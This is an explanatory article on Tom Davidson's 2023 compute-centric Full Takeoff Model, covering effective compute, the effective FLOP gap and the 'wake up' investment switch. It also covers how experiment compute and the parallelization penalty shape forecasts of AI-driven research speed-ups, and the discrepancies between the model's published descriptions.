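# Experiment compute in the 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff

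## How the model works

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how AI progress, research spending and the wider economy might drive one another as AI takes over more human work. Tom Davidson designed it for a June 2023 report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch wrote the code, ran the simulations and built the playground, a website where anyone can change the model's parameters and rerun it, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

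Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, set out to estimate takeoff time, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's choice of repair plan counts but the physical labour does not. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit AI into the work within a year if they made that a priority. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for human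 labour, so automating 20% of tasks would be worth on the order of $10 trillion a year.

Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to train AI with transformative effects on the economy. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip) such training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithms forward along fairly steady trends to estimate the year when a training run would be large enough.

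Davidson made two large changes. Hardware and algorithms now improve in response to research effort instead of at preset rates, and AI systems that fall well short of full automation already contribute to that effort. According to Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's treatment of automation draws on earlier macroeconomic work, such as a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

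The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. If the algorithms of some later year need only a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each physical FLOP counts as ten. The unit is then the 2020-FLOP. For the largest training run in the world at a given time,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

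where "software" stands for the efficiency of algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on FLOP)

These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that grows at rate g for t years rises by a factor of e^(gt). Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which a weaker AI takes 1e30 2020-FLOP to train (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and AI able to do every cognitive task takes 1e36, a millionfold more. If spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each, effective compute grows at 110% a year, and the millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

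Davidson makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with 2020 ideas, provided that experts had a few years to experiment with it. Every later advance in algorithms then reduces the amount needed. The model does not separately represent a wholly new approach to AI or a shortage of training data.

Takeoff in the model starts with AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends with AI that can do all of them. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the later AI than the earlier one. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

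The evidence for this number is thin and inconsistent. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, so if full capability takes 1e36, the gap cannot exceed about 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson also doubted that a run 300 times larger than the largest at the time would reach the 20% mark, which lowers the maximum to nine. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. Studies relating brain size to IQ imply, if one extrapolates "heroically" (Davidson's word), that a brain ten times larger would gain some 120 IQ points. An AI model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

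The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, but machines are far better at some tasks than at others. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and do almost nothing else. Such uneven abilities would let AI automate a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest, which widens the gap. However, handing over parts of a job may be so awkward that firms get little use out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job, which would narrow the gap.

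### One timestep

The simulation moves forward in small steps of time, and each step runs through the same loop.

The model first multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That figure determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can now perform. In the best-guess settings, 1e32 2020-FLOP corresponds to 20% of tasks and 1e36 to all of them, and the levels for other shares are fitted around these two.

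In the model, AI automates a task only when it can perform the task and there is enough runtime compute, the compute that runs trained systems, for it to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only once it can write more than a billion comparable ones a day. Runtime compute seldom limits automation, because training takes so much more compute than running. Davidson estimated that running one AI worker takes 1e16 2020-FLOP per second. A training run of 1e36 2020-FLOP that lasts about four months uses roughly 1e29 per second, and the same chips could afterwards run some ten trillion such workers. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, counting runtime compute usually shifts the takeoff time by less than a year. The exception is if capable AI takes little compute to train, because fewer chips would then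 be available to run it.

Automation next increases the amount of research done. Suppose that AI takes over half of the tasks in a research field. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers. AI at least keeps pace on its own half, so total research input doubles. AI workers soon outnumber the people they replaced, which raises input further, up to a limit that depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest of the work. Under Davidson's settings, automating 50% of tasks multiplies research input by between two and eight, and automating 20% multiplies it by between about 1.2 and two. These gains multiply with those from hiring. If firms double their human research effort while AI doubles what each unit of effort achieves, input rises fourfold. Davidson also made research tasks in software and hardware slightly easier to automate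 than work in general, so AI might be doing 40% of research by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

Research then improves software and FLOP per dollar, and economic growth leaves more money for chips. If AI lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The next training run therefore uses more effective compute, so AI can perform more tasks, and the loop repeats.

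The code relies mainly on three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which fixes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. The inputs are capital, labour and effective compute, along with the current level of automation and a general productivity term. In software research, physical compute for experiments replaces capital. The output determines how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next timestep, while labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

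### From research effort to progress

To turn research input into better software and hardware, Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model. Economists use this kind of model to describe fields in which progress comes from research but each further advance takes more work than the last. *Takeoff speeds report* condenses it into one rule: each time cumulative research input doubles, output doubles r times. Cumulative input is all the research ever done in the field, and output is either software or FLOP per dollar. In terms of growth rates,

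g(output) = r × g(cumulative input)

In a field with 100 researcher-years behind it and r equal to 2, another 100 researcher-years double the cumulative input, and output doubles twice, to four times its old level. The next fourfold improvement takes 200 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 400. With a constant staff, progress therefore slows, because each year's work adds a smaller fraction to the total. Steady progress requires research effort, from people or AI, to keep growing. If cumulative input grows at 10% a year, for example, output grows at 20%.

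*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also treats research this way, with semi-endogenous growth in hardware and software at its core.

### Wake up

In 2023 the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and Davidson believed that AI could add tens of trillions to yearly output even before it reached full capability. He concluded that investment would speed up sharply once governments, investors and large companies understood the stakes. The model represents this as a single moment called "wake up", which comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks according to the main text of the summary, or 3% according to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition. Both figures are below the 20% at which takeoff begins.

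Several growth rates change at that moment. Human effort in software research grows at 25% a year instead of 20%, and human labour and equipment in hardware research grow at 17% instead of about 4%. The world's spending on AI chips grows at about 22% a year, a rate Davidson estimated from chipmakers' revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. Developers also devote a rapidly rising fraction of the world's chips to the largest training run. Davidson thought this fraction could reach about 10%. In 2022 that would have been a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase, but he expected the possible increase to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

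Davidson called his treatment of investment "hacky" because the model does not calculate what firms stand to gain from a training run and simply switches from one set of growth rates to another. Real investors are unlikely to change their minds all at once.

Even a switch this abrupt affects progress slowly, because the growth rule depends on cumulative input. Suppose a field has a stock of 100 units of past research and researchers add 5 units a year, so the stock grows at 5%. If their yearly effort then starts growing at 17%, a year later they are adding about 5.9 units a year to a stock of 105, which is growing at 5.6%. After eight years they are adding 19.5 units a year to a stock of 185, and its growth rate has only just passed 10%. The old research still makes up more than half of the total, and it keeps the growth rate down until newer work outweighs it. For hardware, Davidson found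 that FLOP per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new growth rate.

Davidson suspected that this made the model too conservative. If funders doubled yearly research spending overnight, from 5 units to 10, the stock's growth rate would immediately double to 10%, although the stock itself would still take years to double. The simulation leaves out this one-off jump. But Davidson was unsure whether the research sector could use that much money well so quickly.

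### The best-guess run

Davidson estimated the takeoff time in stages, using a gap of four orders of magnitude throughout. He began with a toy model in which human investment rises after wake up but AI does none of the research. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the fraction of the world's chips that goes into one run. Raising that fraction can supply one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three have to come from better software, better hardware and more chips, which takes about 8 years at 0.4 a year.

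The Full Takeoff Model treats human investment in more detail than the toy model and includes frictions that the toy model ignores, such as the time new chip designs take to reach production. Without automation, these refinements lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. When AI also does research and raises GDP, takeoff shortens to about 5 years. The 5-year figure comes from Davidson's best-guess settings. Across many runs with randomly drawn settings, the median was closer to 3 years.

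Automation thus shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and a rough calculation in the summary's footnotes gives the same ratio. Let x be the distance left to full automation, which falls from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, so going from 20% automation to 100%, a distance of 0.8, takes 0.8 units of time. If the speed is instead 1/x, which reaches 2 when x is 0.5 and keeps rising, the same distance takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. Most of that time is spent in the early part, when AI still does little of the work.

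All of these figures are guesses from 2023. Davidson set the training requirement at 1e36 FLOP, ten times the Bio Anchors median of 1e35, because he thought AI that can do every cognitive task would be harder to build than AI that merely transforms the economy. With that requirement, the best-guess run reached full automation in 2044. He described his estimates of investment and research returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". At the time, he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing part of their research. The best models could often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

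## What goes into software and hardware research

Research in the Full Takeoff Model draws on human labour, AI labour and physical resources that neither people nor AI can replace. Hardware researchers need machines and other equipment. Software researchers need chips to run experiments, such as small training runs that test new algorithms. These chips come from the same world supply used to train the largest model and run AI workers.

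### Three uses of compute

The compute used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform. Runtime compute determines how many AI workers there are, and experiment compute determines how many research ideas they and human researchers can test.

As with investment, Davidson gave the shares preset growth paths and ceilings instead of calculating the most profitable split. In a diagram in Coefficient Giving's edition of the summary, growing fractions of the world's capital, labour and effective compute move into hardware and software research as AI takes on more tasks, and the rest produces goods and services. The fractions of compute going to research rise rapidly after wake up.

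The 10% ceiling on the largest training run is a share of the FLOP that the world's chips could perform in a year. A developer might reach it by using 30% of the world's compute for four months. Davidson based the estimate of the yearly total on about ten hours of work by Drew Lohn of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Lohn's figures imply that the world's stand-alone graphics processors could perform around 2e28 FLOP in a year of constant use. Counting the weaker processors in phones and similar devices raises the total to about 2e29. Davidson warned that these totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

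How fast the training share rises after wake up is less clear. The summary says it rises about threefold a year, but also gives a continuous growth rate of 72%, which would only double the share each year. *Takeoff speeds report* gives two continuous rates, one of about 110%, which does triple the share each year, and one of about 75%. A tenfold rise takes about two years at the higher rate and three at the lower. Davidson estimated that the fraction of AI chips used in a single training run grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He expected slower growth in future because engineers would struggle to spread training efficiently over more and more chips.

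A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary caps AI workers in software research at about 20% of the world's compute. The full report also gives a 10% ceiling for these workers, separate from the 10% limit on the largest training run. It is unclear which of the two ceilings the released code uses. The summary gives no ceiling or growth rate for experiment compute.

Developers can make up for some missing training compute with more runtime compute, because a model often performs better when it has longer to think. For example, it might generate many answers and submit the best. OpenAI found that choosing the best of 100 solutions to a maths problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson suggested that a training run ten times too small for full automation might still be enough if the AI could think for 100 times as long.

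Davidson thought that letting AIs think for longer could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of between ten and a thousand. This tradeoff looked promising to him because the best-guess settings eventually allow ten trillion AI workers, far more than the tens of thousands of people who worked on leading AI software in 2023. Adding the tradeoff to the simulation brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess run.

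### From human to AI labour

A simple equation shows how AI labour takes over from human labour as automation advances. Let L be the amount of human labour in a field of research, C the effective compute that runs AI workers there, and f the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. The yearly research input I is then

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Before any automation, f is 0 and the input is L. When AI does everything, f is 1 and the input is C. When f is 0.5, the input is the square root of L × C, so people and AI have equal weight.

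Suppose AI supplies a thousand times as much labour as people do, with both measured in human-worker equivalents. If AI has automated 20% of tasks, the equation gives about four times the input that people would supply alone. At 50% automation it gives 32 times, and at 90% about 500 times. A large AI workforce therefore adds little relative to its size as long as people still do most kinds of task.

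The form of the equation follows from a particular picture of research. A field consists of many equally important tasks, and the total input is the geometric mean of the work done on each. A geometric mean punishes neglect: if nobody does one of the tasks, the total is zero. Workers spread themselves evenly over the tasks that are open to them, so each human task receives L/(1−f) of labour and each automated task receives C/f. Written out in full, the input is

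I = (L/(1−f))^(1−f) × (C/f)^f

The shorter equation leaves out the two divisors, which represent the gain from concentrating people on fewer tasks and AI on the rest. At 50% automation, this gain doubles research input.

The simulation replaces this product with a CES function, which makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. With the product, research input has no upper limit. Given enough AI workers, it could rise a millionfold even if AI had automated only a fifth of the tasks, whereas under Davidson's CES settings it could at most double. Under those settings, automating 75% of tasks multiplies research input by between four and about 60.

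The simple equation also gives a rough idea of how much the disputed ceiling on AI software workers matters. Lowering the ceiling from 20% to 10% of the world's compute halves C once it applies. Research input then falls by 13% if AI does a fifth of the tasks, 29% if it does half, and 50% if it does them all, so the difference is largest near the end of takeoff.

Both versions of the equation assume that people move to new work the moment AI takes over their old tasks. Davidson acknowledged that this is unrealistic, especially if AI replaces whole jobs. The assumption is more reasonable where AI takes over one part of a job, such as writing routine code, and the same person does the rest. Davidson also expected few delays in adopting AI in AI research and chip production. Neither industry deals directly with the public, so he thought they would face less regulation and less resistance from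 distrustful customers.

### Compute for experiments

Even a field with unlimited labour may need chips to find out which ideas work. According to the summary, the model therefore assigns a fixed fraction of software research to physical compute for experiments. In the simplified form, with X for experiment compute and α (alpha) for its share, the equation becomes

I = X^α × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^(1−α)

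Here f is the automated fraction of the cognitive tasks only. If α were 0.3 and AI had automated half of the cognitive tasks, experiments would account for 30% of software research, and people and AI for 35% each. Further automation would reduce the human share to zero but leave the experiments' share at 30%.

In this equation, C is measured in effective compute, which grows when algorithms improve, while X is measured in physical compute. A laboratory might have chips that perform 1e22 FLOP per second for AI workers and the same amount for experiments. Davidson estimates that each worker needs 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, so the first set of chips could run a million workers. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the same chips can run ten million workers, but the compute for experiments is still 1e22 FLOP per second, so ten times as many workers have to share it.

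If AI does all the cognitive work and α is again 0.3, this tenfold improvement in algorithms multiplies research input by 10^0.7, or about five. If experiment compute were also measured as effective compute, the input would rise tenfold. Better hardware and more chips can increase both X and C, so they do not have this limitation.

Treating experiment compute as physical compute makes sense if researchers have to test ideas on something close to the largest current models. When algorithms improve, developers tend to train more capable models instead of using less compute, so a realistic test may take as many FLOP as before. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the possibility that greater efficiency does not substantially reduce the compute experiments need.

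Davidson's summary counts physical compute, whereas *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* assumes that new ideas raise the productivity of compute as well as labour. This is also defensible, because if a researcher can answer a question with a model of some fixed ability, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to train such a model to a tenth, the same chips can run ten times as many tests. The right choice depends on how many research questions small models can answer. Counting physical compute makes it harder for software progress to speed up further software progress.

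More compute might also make new kinds of experiment possible. For example, some behaviour might appear only in very large models, and no number of small experiments would reveal it. The software equation cannot represent this, because it treats additional compute only as more of the same input.

The model's estimate of software progress rests on data that include little about experiments. Davidson based past growth in research input on a dissertation by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, who counted people who published machine learning papers and weighted them by the average pay of scientists in their countries. From 2012 to 2020, this measure grew at about 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked items). Davidson thought the true rates were probably lower and settled on 20% for recent growth. As a measure of progress, he considered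 the fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That compute had halved every 16 months, but he more cautiously assumed that the algorithms relevant to fully capable AI had doubled in efficiency only every 2.5 years.

From these figures Davidson concluded that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software. The research inputs in this calculation are people and their pay. Compute for AI also grew in this period, with the FLOP used in the largest training runs rising 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If laboratories also had much more compute for experiments, some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may have come from additional chips.

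### Equipment in hardware research

Physical equipment plays the same part in hardware research as experiment compute does in the summary's account of software research. Chip researchers need laboratories, test machines and production lines, and better ideas alone cannot replace them. Davidson gave equipment a share of 0.3. With K for the amount of equipment, the simplified equation is

I = K^0.3 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.7

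Doubling the equipment alone raises research input by 23%. Doubling human and AI labour together raises it by 62%, and doubling both equipment and labour doubles it. The summary does not explain why the exponent on equipment is 0.3. The figure is close to the one-third share of national income that economists commonly assign to capital, but whether Davidson took it from there is unconfirmed.

As with labour, the simulation replaces the product with a CES function, which creates an upper limit. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold. The corresponding limit for the whole economy is about six, so shortages of equipment restrict the output of goods and services far more than they restrict chip research.

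The supply of equipment for chip research also grows during takeoff, because faster economic growth adds to the world's capital and some of that capital goes into hardware research. It grows somewhat faster than the 17% a year that Davidson assumed for human labour after wake up.

The historical data for hardware include equipment, unlike the data for software. Davidson took a series for spending on semiconductor research from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper on the falling productivity of research, and compared the growth of cumulative spending with the growth of FLOP per dollar.

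| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson's central estimate for the present returns to hardware research is 5.2, and the model lowers it as chips approach physical limits. Even so, a given percentage increase in research raises FLOP per dollar about four times as much as it raises software efficiency.

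This comparison depends on which research counts as hardware research. Davidson used the semiconductor industry's research budget, about $80 billion in 2022. All computing and electronics research cost about $400 billion, while research aimed at AI chips may have cost only a few billion. AI chip research matters more over short periods, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI. Over longer periods the industry may need new kinds of hardware, which depend on the broader research. Davidson therefore thought the model might underestimate hardware progress at first and overestimate it later.

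### From chip designs to working chips

The model includes a delay between hardware research and the production of the resulting chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade a factory or build a new one. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a chip factory. If the number of factories doubled in the time it takes to build one, production would grow 14% to 35% a year. He considered that assumption optimistic, and his central estimate for growth in the world's spending on AI chips was 22%.

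The model also distinguishes the chips made in a year from all the chips in use. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips can perform 200 units of computation and factories add 100 units a year. If the design doesn't change and no chips wear out, the stock reaches 300 a year later. If a new design doubles the performance of every chip made that year, the stock reaches 400, which is only a third more than it would have been with the old design. It takes years of production for the new design to make up most of the stock.

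Manufacturing delays apply to chips for every use, so a breakthrough in chip design can eventually relieve a shortage of experiment compute, but not within the first months. Software improvements have no comparable delay in the model. They raise the number of AI workers on chips that are already running, so during rapid software progress the number of AI workers could grow faster than experiment compute.

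To simplify his discussion of investment, Davidson treated spending on FLOP as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip. This leaves out the price rises that would occur if demand grew faster than factories could expand. A laboratory that doubled its budget during a shortage might get far less than twice as many chips.

### Conflicting accounts of the released model

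The summary and the full report differ on whether the simulation includes a shortage of experiment compute. According to the summary, a limited amount of physical compute "has the potential to bottleneck software progress". But according to passages in Part 1 of *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation omits this bottleneck. These passages give capital 0% of the tasks in software research and apply the equipment term only to hardware research. In the software equation, α would then be zero, so X would drop out and people and AI would supply the whole research input.

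The overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* does not resolve the conflict. It gives all three production functions the same inputs, including capital and effective compute. Read literally, it implies that software research uses ordinary capital and that all its compute is effective compute. Neither the summary nor the passages in Part 1 describe software research that way, so the overview may be using general terms for all three functions.

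*Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's public repository for the simulation's code, takes its parameter values from a separate spreadsheet that users can copy and edit. The instructions mention the parameters full_automation_requirement (the effective compute needed for full automation) and flop_gap (the effective FLOP gap), but give no name or default value for experiment compute. They also describe the code as unfinished and say that readers should not look at it yet. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the released model has a separate term for experiment compute and, if so, what its default share is.

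The documents also disagree about several other settings:

| Quantity | Full report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on hardware research spending | 3% of world output | 1% of world output |
| Most that unlimited cognitive labour can raise GDP without more capital | about 4 times | about 6 times |
| Ceiling on compute for AI software workers | 10% in some passages | about 20% |

In one place, the full report caps yearly spending on chips at 10% of world output, but the question right after that is "Why 30%?" The median takeoff time is 3.6 years in Epoch's description and 2.9 years in the summary.

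Such discrepancies suggest that the documents describe different versions of the model. The report was still a draft when Davidson (2023) announced it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* on 23 January, five months before its publication. Davidson may have added experiment compute late and left older passages in Part 1 unchanged. The summary may also describe a feature that was never active in the code.

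If the released model has no term for experiment compute, its runs with a fast takeoff assume that researchers always have enough chips for their experiments. Those runs therefore provide no evidence about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow takeoff.

### Time, scale and data

Even the summary's equation represents experiments only as a quantity of computation and leaves out how long they take. A training run may last for months, and researchers often need its result before they can decide what to try next. Additional workers can start other experiments in the meantime if there are enough chips, but they still have to wait for that result.

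*Pseudocode for the model*, an outline of a different takeoff simulation, models experiments individually. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. It randomly assigns each one an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and separate times for experiment design, software design, programming, running and analysis, in weeks at 2023 speeds. Faster workers can therefore shorten the programming time without necessarily shortening the running time.

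Suppose an experiment takes two weeks to design and program, four weeks to run and one week to analyse. If AI makes every stage except the running time ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.3 weeks instead of seven, so a series of such experiments done one after another goes only 1.6 times as fast. The software equation makes no allowance for this waiting. With α at 0.3, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour multiplies research input by five.

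Davidson acknowledged that the need to run expensive experiments or repeat months of training could slow software progress as AI goes from human level to far beyond it. He still expected that transition to take less than a year. His definition of the training requirement allows two to five years of experimenting, but those years are part of a thought experiment about 2020 algorithms, and the simulation does not add them to the duration of takeoff.

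The equation also leaves out the size of individual experiments. Suppose that a convincing test requires 1% as much compute as the largest training run. If that run uses 10 units of compute and researchers have 50 units for experiments, they can carry out 500 tests. If the largest run then grows to 100 units, the same 50 units are enough for only 50 tests. X has not changed, so the drop in the number of tests does not affect the equation's result. The problem could be serious just after wake up, when developers in the model rapidly increase the fraction of the world's chips that goes into the largest run.

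Hardware research has similar limits. Engineers may need to make a new chip and test it before they know whether the design works, and each attempt takes time. Davidson listed the need for physical experiments as one reason hardware progress might be slower than the simulation predicts. The equipment term can represent a shortage of test machines, but not the delay from a test that takes three months on any machine.

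The model does not include data. AI systems learn from text and other examples, and also by practising in environments, which are simulated settings where they attempt tasks and receive feedback. Researchers may have enough chips to train and test a system but lack suitable data or environments. Davidson thought takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if good data and environments take a long time to produce, and faster if people or AI can produce them quickly.

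Davidson suggested that a fuller model might define a combined gap, which developers could cross with more compute, better data or both. Rising investment and automation would help produce data, much as they do software and chips. But compute had an established trend, and he noted that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

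## The penalty for doing research in parallel

Hiring more researchers can bring disappointing results even in a field with plenty of chips, machines and data. People who work at the same time duplicate one another's experiments and spend part of their day coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The Full Takeoff Model represents it with the parallelization penalty, an exponent λ (lambda) on each year's research input. If a field puts in an amount I in one year, that year adds only

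effective input = I^λ

to the cumulative research from which the model calculates progress.

If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and lower values mean a larger penalty. If λ is 0.7, doubling the year's effort multiplies the effective input by 2^0.7, or 1.62. Ten times the effort gives five times the effective input, and a hundred times gives 25 times.

The penalty depends on how many people work at once, so a small team working for a long time achieves more than a large team that does the same amount of work quickly. Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary compares 10 researchers working for 10 years with 100 working for one year, which are both 100 researcher-years. With λ at 0.7, the small team adds about 5 units of effective research a year (10^0.7), or 50 in total. The large team adds 25 (100^0.7) in its one year.

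The playground sets λ to 0.7 by default, according to *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique posted online with Davidson's encouragement. The review tried a value of 0.1, so users can set λ at least that low. The lowest and highest values in Davidson's own tests are unconfirmed, but a footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* gives his best guess as roughly two thirds.

The reviewer argues for a harsher penalty in AI because rival companies and countries duplicate work as they compete for a lucrative technology, and because a boom attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones. In the discussion below the review, a reader objected that secretive competitors and ill-informed investors are common in other industries too. The reviewer agreed that the argument needed a comparison with other fields, but still expected AI hype to draw in unusually many inexpert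 investors. However, bad investment is a different problem from crowding, since a foolish project wastes money even if nobody else is working on the same thing. These arguments are reasons to expect some penalty, but they don't help in choosing between 0.7 and 0.1.

### Why past growth does not reveal λ

Historical data cannot settle the matter either, at least if research effort has grown steadily. Suppose that yearly input grows at a constant rate g. Then I^λ grows at λ × g, and so does the cumulative total. Each doubling of that total doubles output r times, so

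g(output) = r × λ × g(yearly input)

An economist who observes the growth of output and input can calculate only the product r × λ. Davidson got his figure of 1.25 for software by dividing one growth rate by the other, so it estimates this product and equals r only if there is no penalty. If λ is 0.7, r has to be about 1.8, and if λ is 0.5, r has to be 2.5. All of these pairs fit the past data equally well. For hardware, a λ of 0.7 likewise raises r from 5.2 to 7.4.

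If researchers have been getting in one another's way, the staff added in past decades contributed less than their numbers suggest. The progress made in that time must then have come from a smaller effective amount of research, so each unit of research must have been more productive.

If r is set to match the historical record, a higher r offsets a lower λ in any forecast of steady growth. For example, if software research input grows at 25% a year, software grows at about 31% a year whether λ is 1 or 0.5. The condition for a software-only singularity also depends on r × λ, so a harsher penalty doesn't make one less likely if r rises to compensate.

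The cancellation fails when the growth of research effort changes. *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a harsher penalty then lengthens the lag before progress speeds up. Effective input grows more slowly than the effort behind it, so new research takes longer to outweigh the old. In the earlier example, a field's yearly effort grew at 5% and then switched to 17%. With no penalty, the growth rate of cumulative research took about eight years to pass 10%. With λ at 0.7 and r raised to match, output goes through the same stages, but each takes 1/0.7 times as long, so the eight years become more than eleven. With λ at 0.1, they become 80.

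Automation could increase research input much more abruptly than hiring does. Suppose AI multiplies it by ten overnight. Software progress immediately becomes ten times faster if λ is 1, five times faster if λ is 0.7, and only 1.3 times faster if λ is 0.1, even with r adjusted in each case. If the input then goes back to growing at its old rate, software eventually gains the same amount in all three cases. But that gain can take decades to arrive if λ is low, and takeoff in the best-guess run lasts only about five years.

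### The bonus for fast thinking

Because the penalty applies to work done at the same time, one very fast researcher should achieve more than many slow ones. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person does 1,000 years of thinking in a year, and all of it counts because the AI works through its ideas one after another. If 1,000 people work side by side for a year, their effective input is only 1000^λ years. The fast AI therefore achieves 1000^(1−λ) times as much. If λ is two thirds, the people's effective input is 100 years and the AI's is 1,000, so the AI achieves ten times as much.

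Davidson took the 1,000-fold speed-up from Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both contributed to his report and thought it possible. The resulting factor of ten is the largest part of the advantage he gave AI researchers over human ones. He multiplied it by three because AI needs no sleep or leisure, while people work about eight hours a day, and by two for better motivation, which gives 60.

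He considered a further factor of 100, since every copy of an AI could be as productive as the most productive person. That would have made the advantage 6,000-fold, but he left it out for research because most researchers are already close to the top of the world's productivity range. For the production of goods and services, he also dropped the speed bonus, which left a factor of six.

In the simulation, the 60-fold advantage reduces the compute needed to replace a human researcher. The full report assumes that the AI for the hardest tasks needs 1e17 2020-FLOP per second. If each such AI does the work of 60 people, matching one human researcher takes about 1.7e15 2020-FLOP per second.

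Davidson may have converted speed into numbers too cautiously. According to the playground's description of λ, quoted in a comment on the review, the exponent applies to the output of the research production function, after AI and human labour are combined. The tenfold bonus is part of that labour, so the exponent reduces it to 10^(2/3), or less than five. For the fast AI's 1,000 years to count in full, the bonus would have to be about 32, which would make the total advantage 190-fold instead of 60-fold. But faster thinking gives this full advantage only if the rest of the research keeps pace, and experiments that take weeks to run will hold it back.

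A change in λ should therefore change several other settings too:

| λ | Effective input when effort doubles | r for software that fits past growth | Bonus for thinking 1,000 times as fast | Total advantage of AI researchers, by Davidson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.25 | none | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 1.8 | 8 times | 48 times |
| 2/3 | 1.59 times | 1.9 | 10 times | 60 times |
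| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.5 | 32 times | 190 times |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 12.5 | 500 times | 3,000 times |

The bonus covers AI workers but not people who work faster because AI helps them. In an example from another comment on the review, AI takes over the coding, which had filled half of the research cycle, so the same researchers finish in half the time. The field has no more people and should be no more crowded, but the model would still count the doubled input as 1.62 times the original.

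Another comment is that a penalty based on human teams may not suit AI at all. Copies of an AI can share what they learn almost instantly and without errors, which might make them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. If so, λ should rise towards 1 as AI takes over the work, but the model keeps it constant.

### How much the penalty matters to takeoff

The summary ranks parameters by how much they affect takeoff speed, and λ comes third, behind the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. For this ranking, Davidson and Epoch moved each parameter from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up and held the others fixed. The returns to software research, r, are ranked separately, just below λ, which implies that r stayed the same while λ changed.

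If so, the test overstated the effect of λ, because it compared scenarios with different histories. With r at 1.25 and research input growing at 20% a year, software grows at 17.5% a year if λ is 0.7 but at only 2.5% if λ is 0.1. Software has improved much faster than that. Holding the 60-fold advantage fixed would add to the error, because a harsher penalty for parallel research makes fast thinking more valuable.

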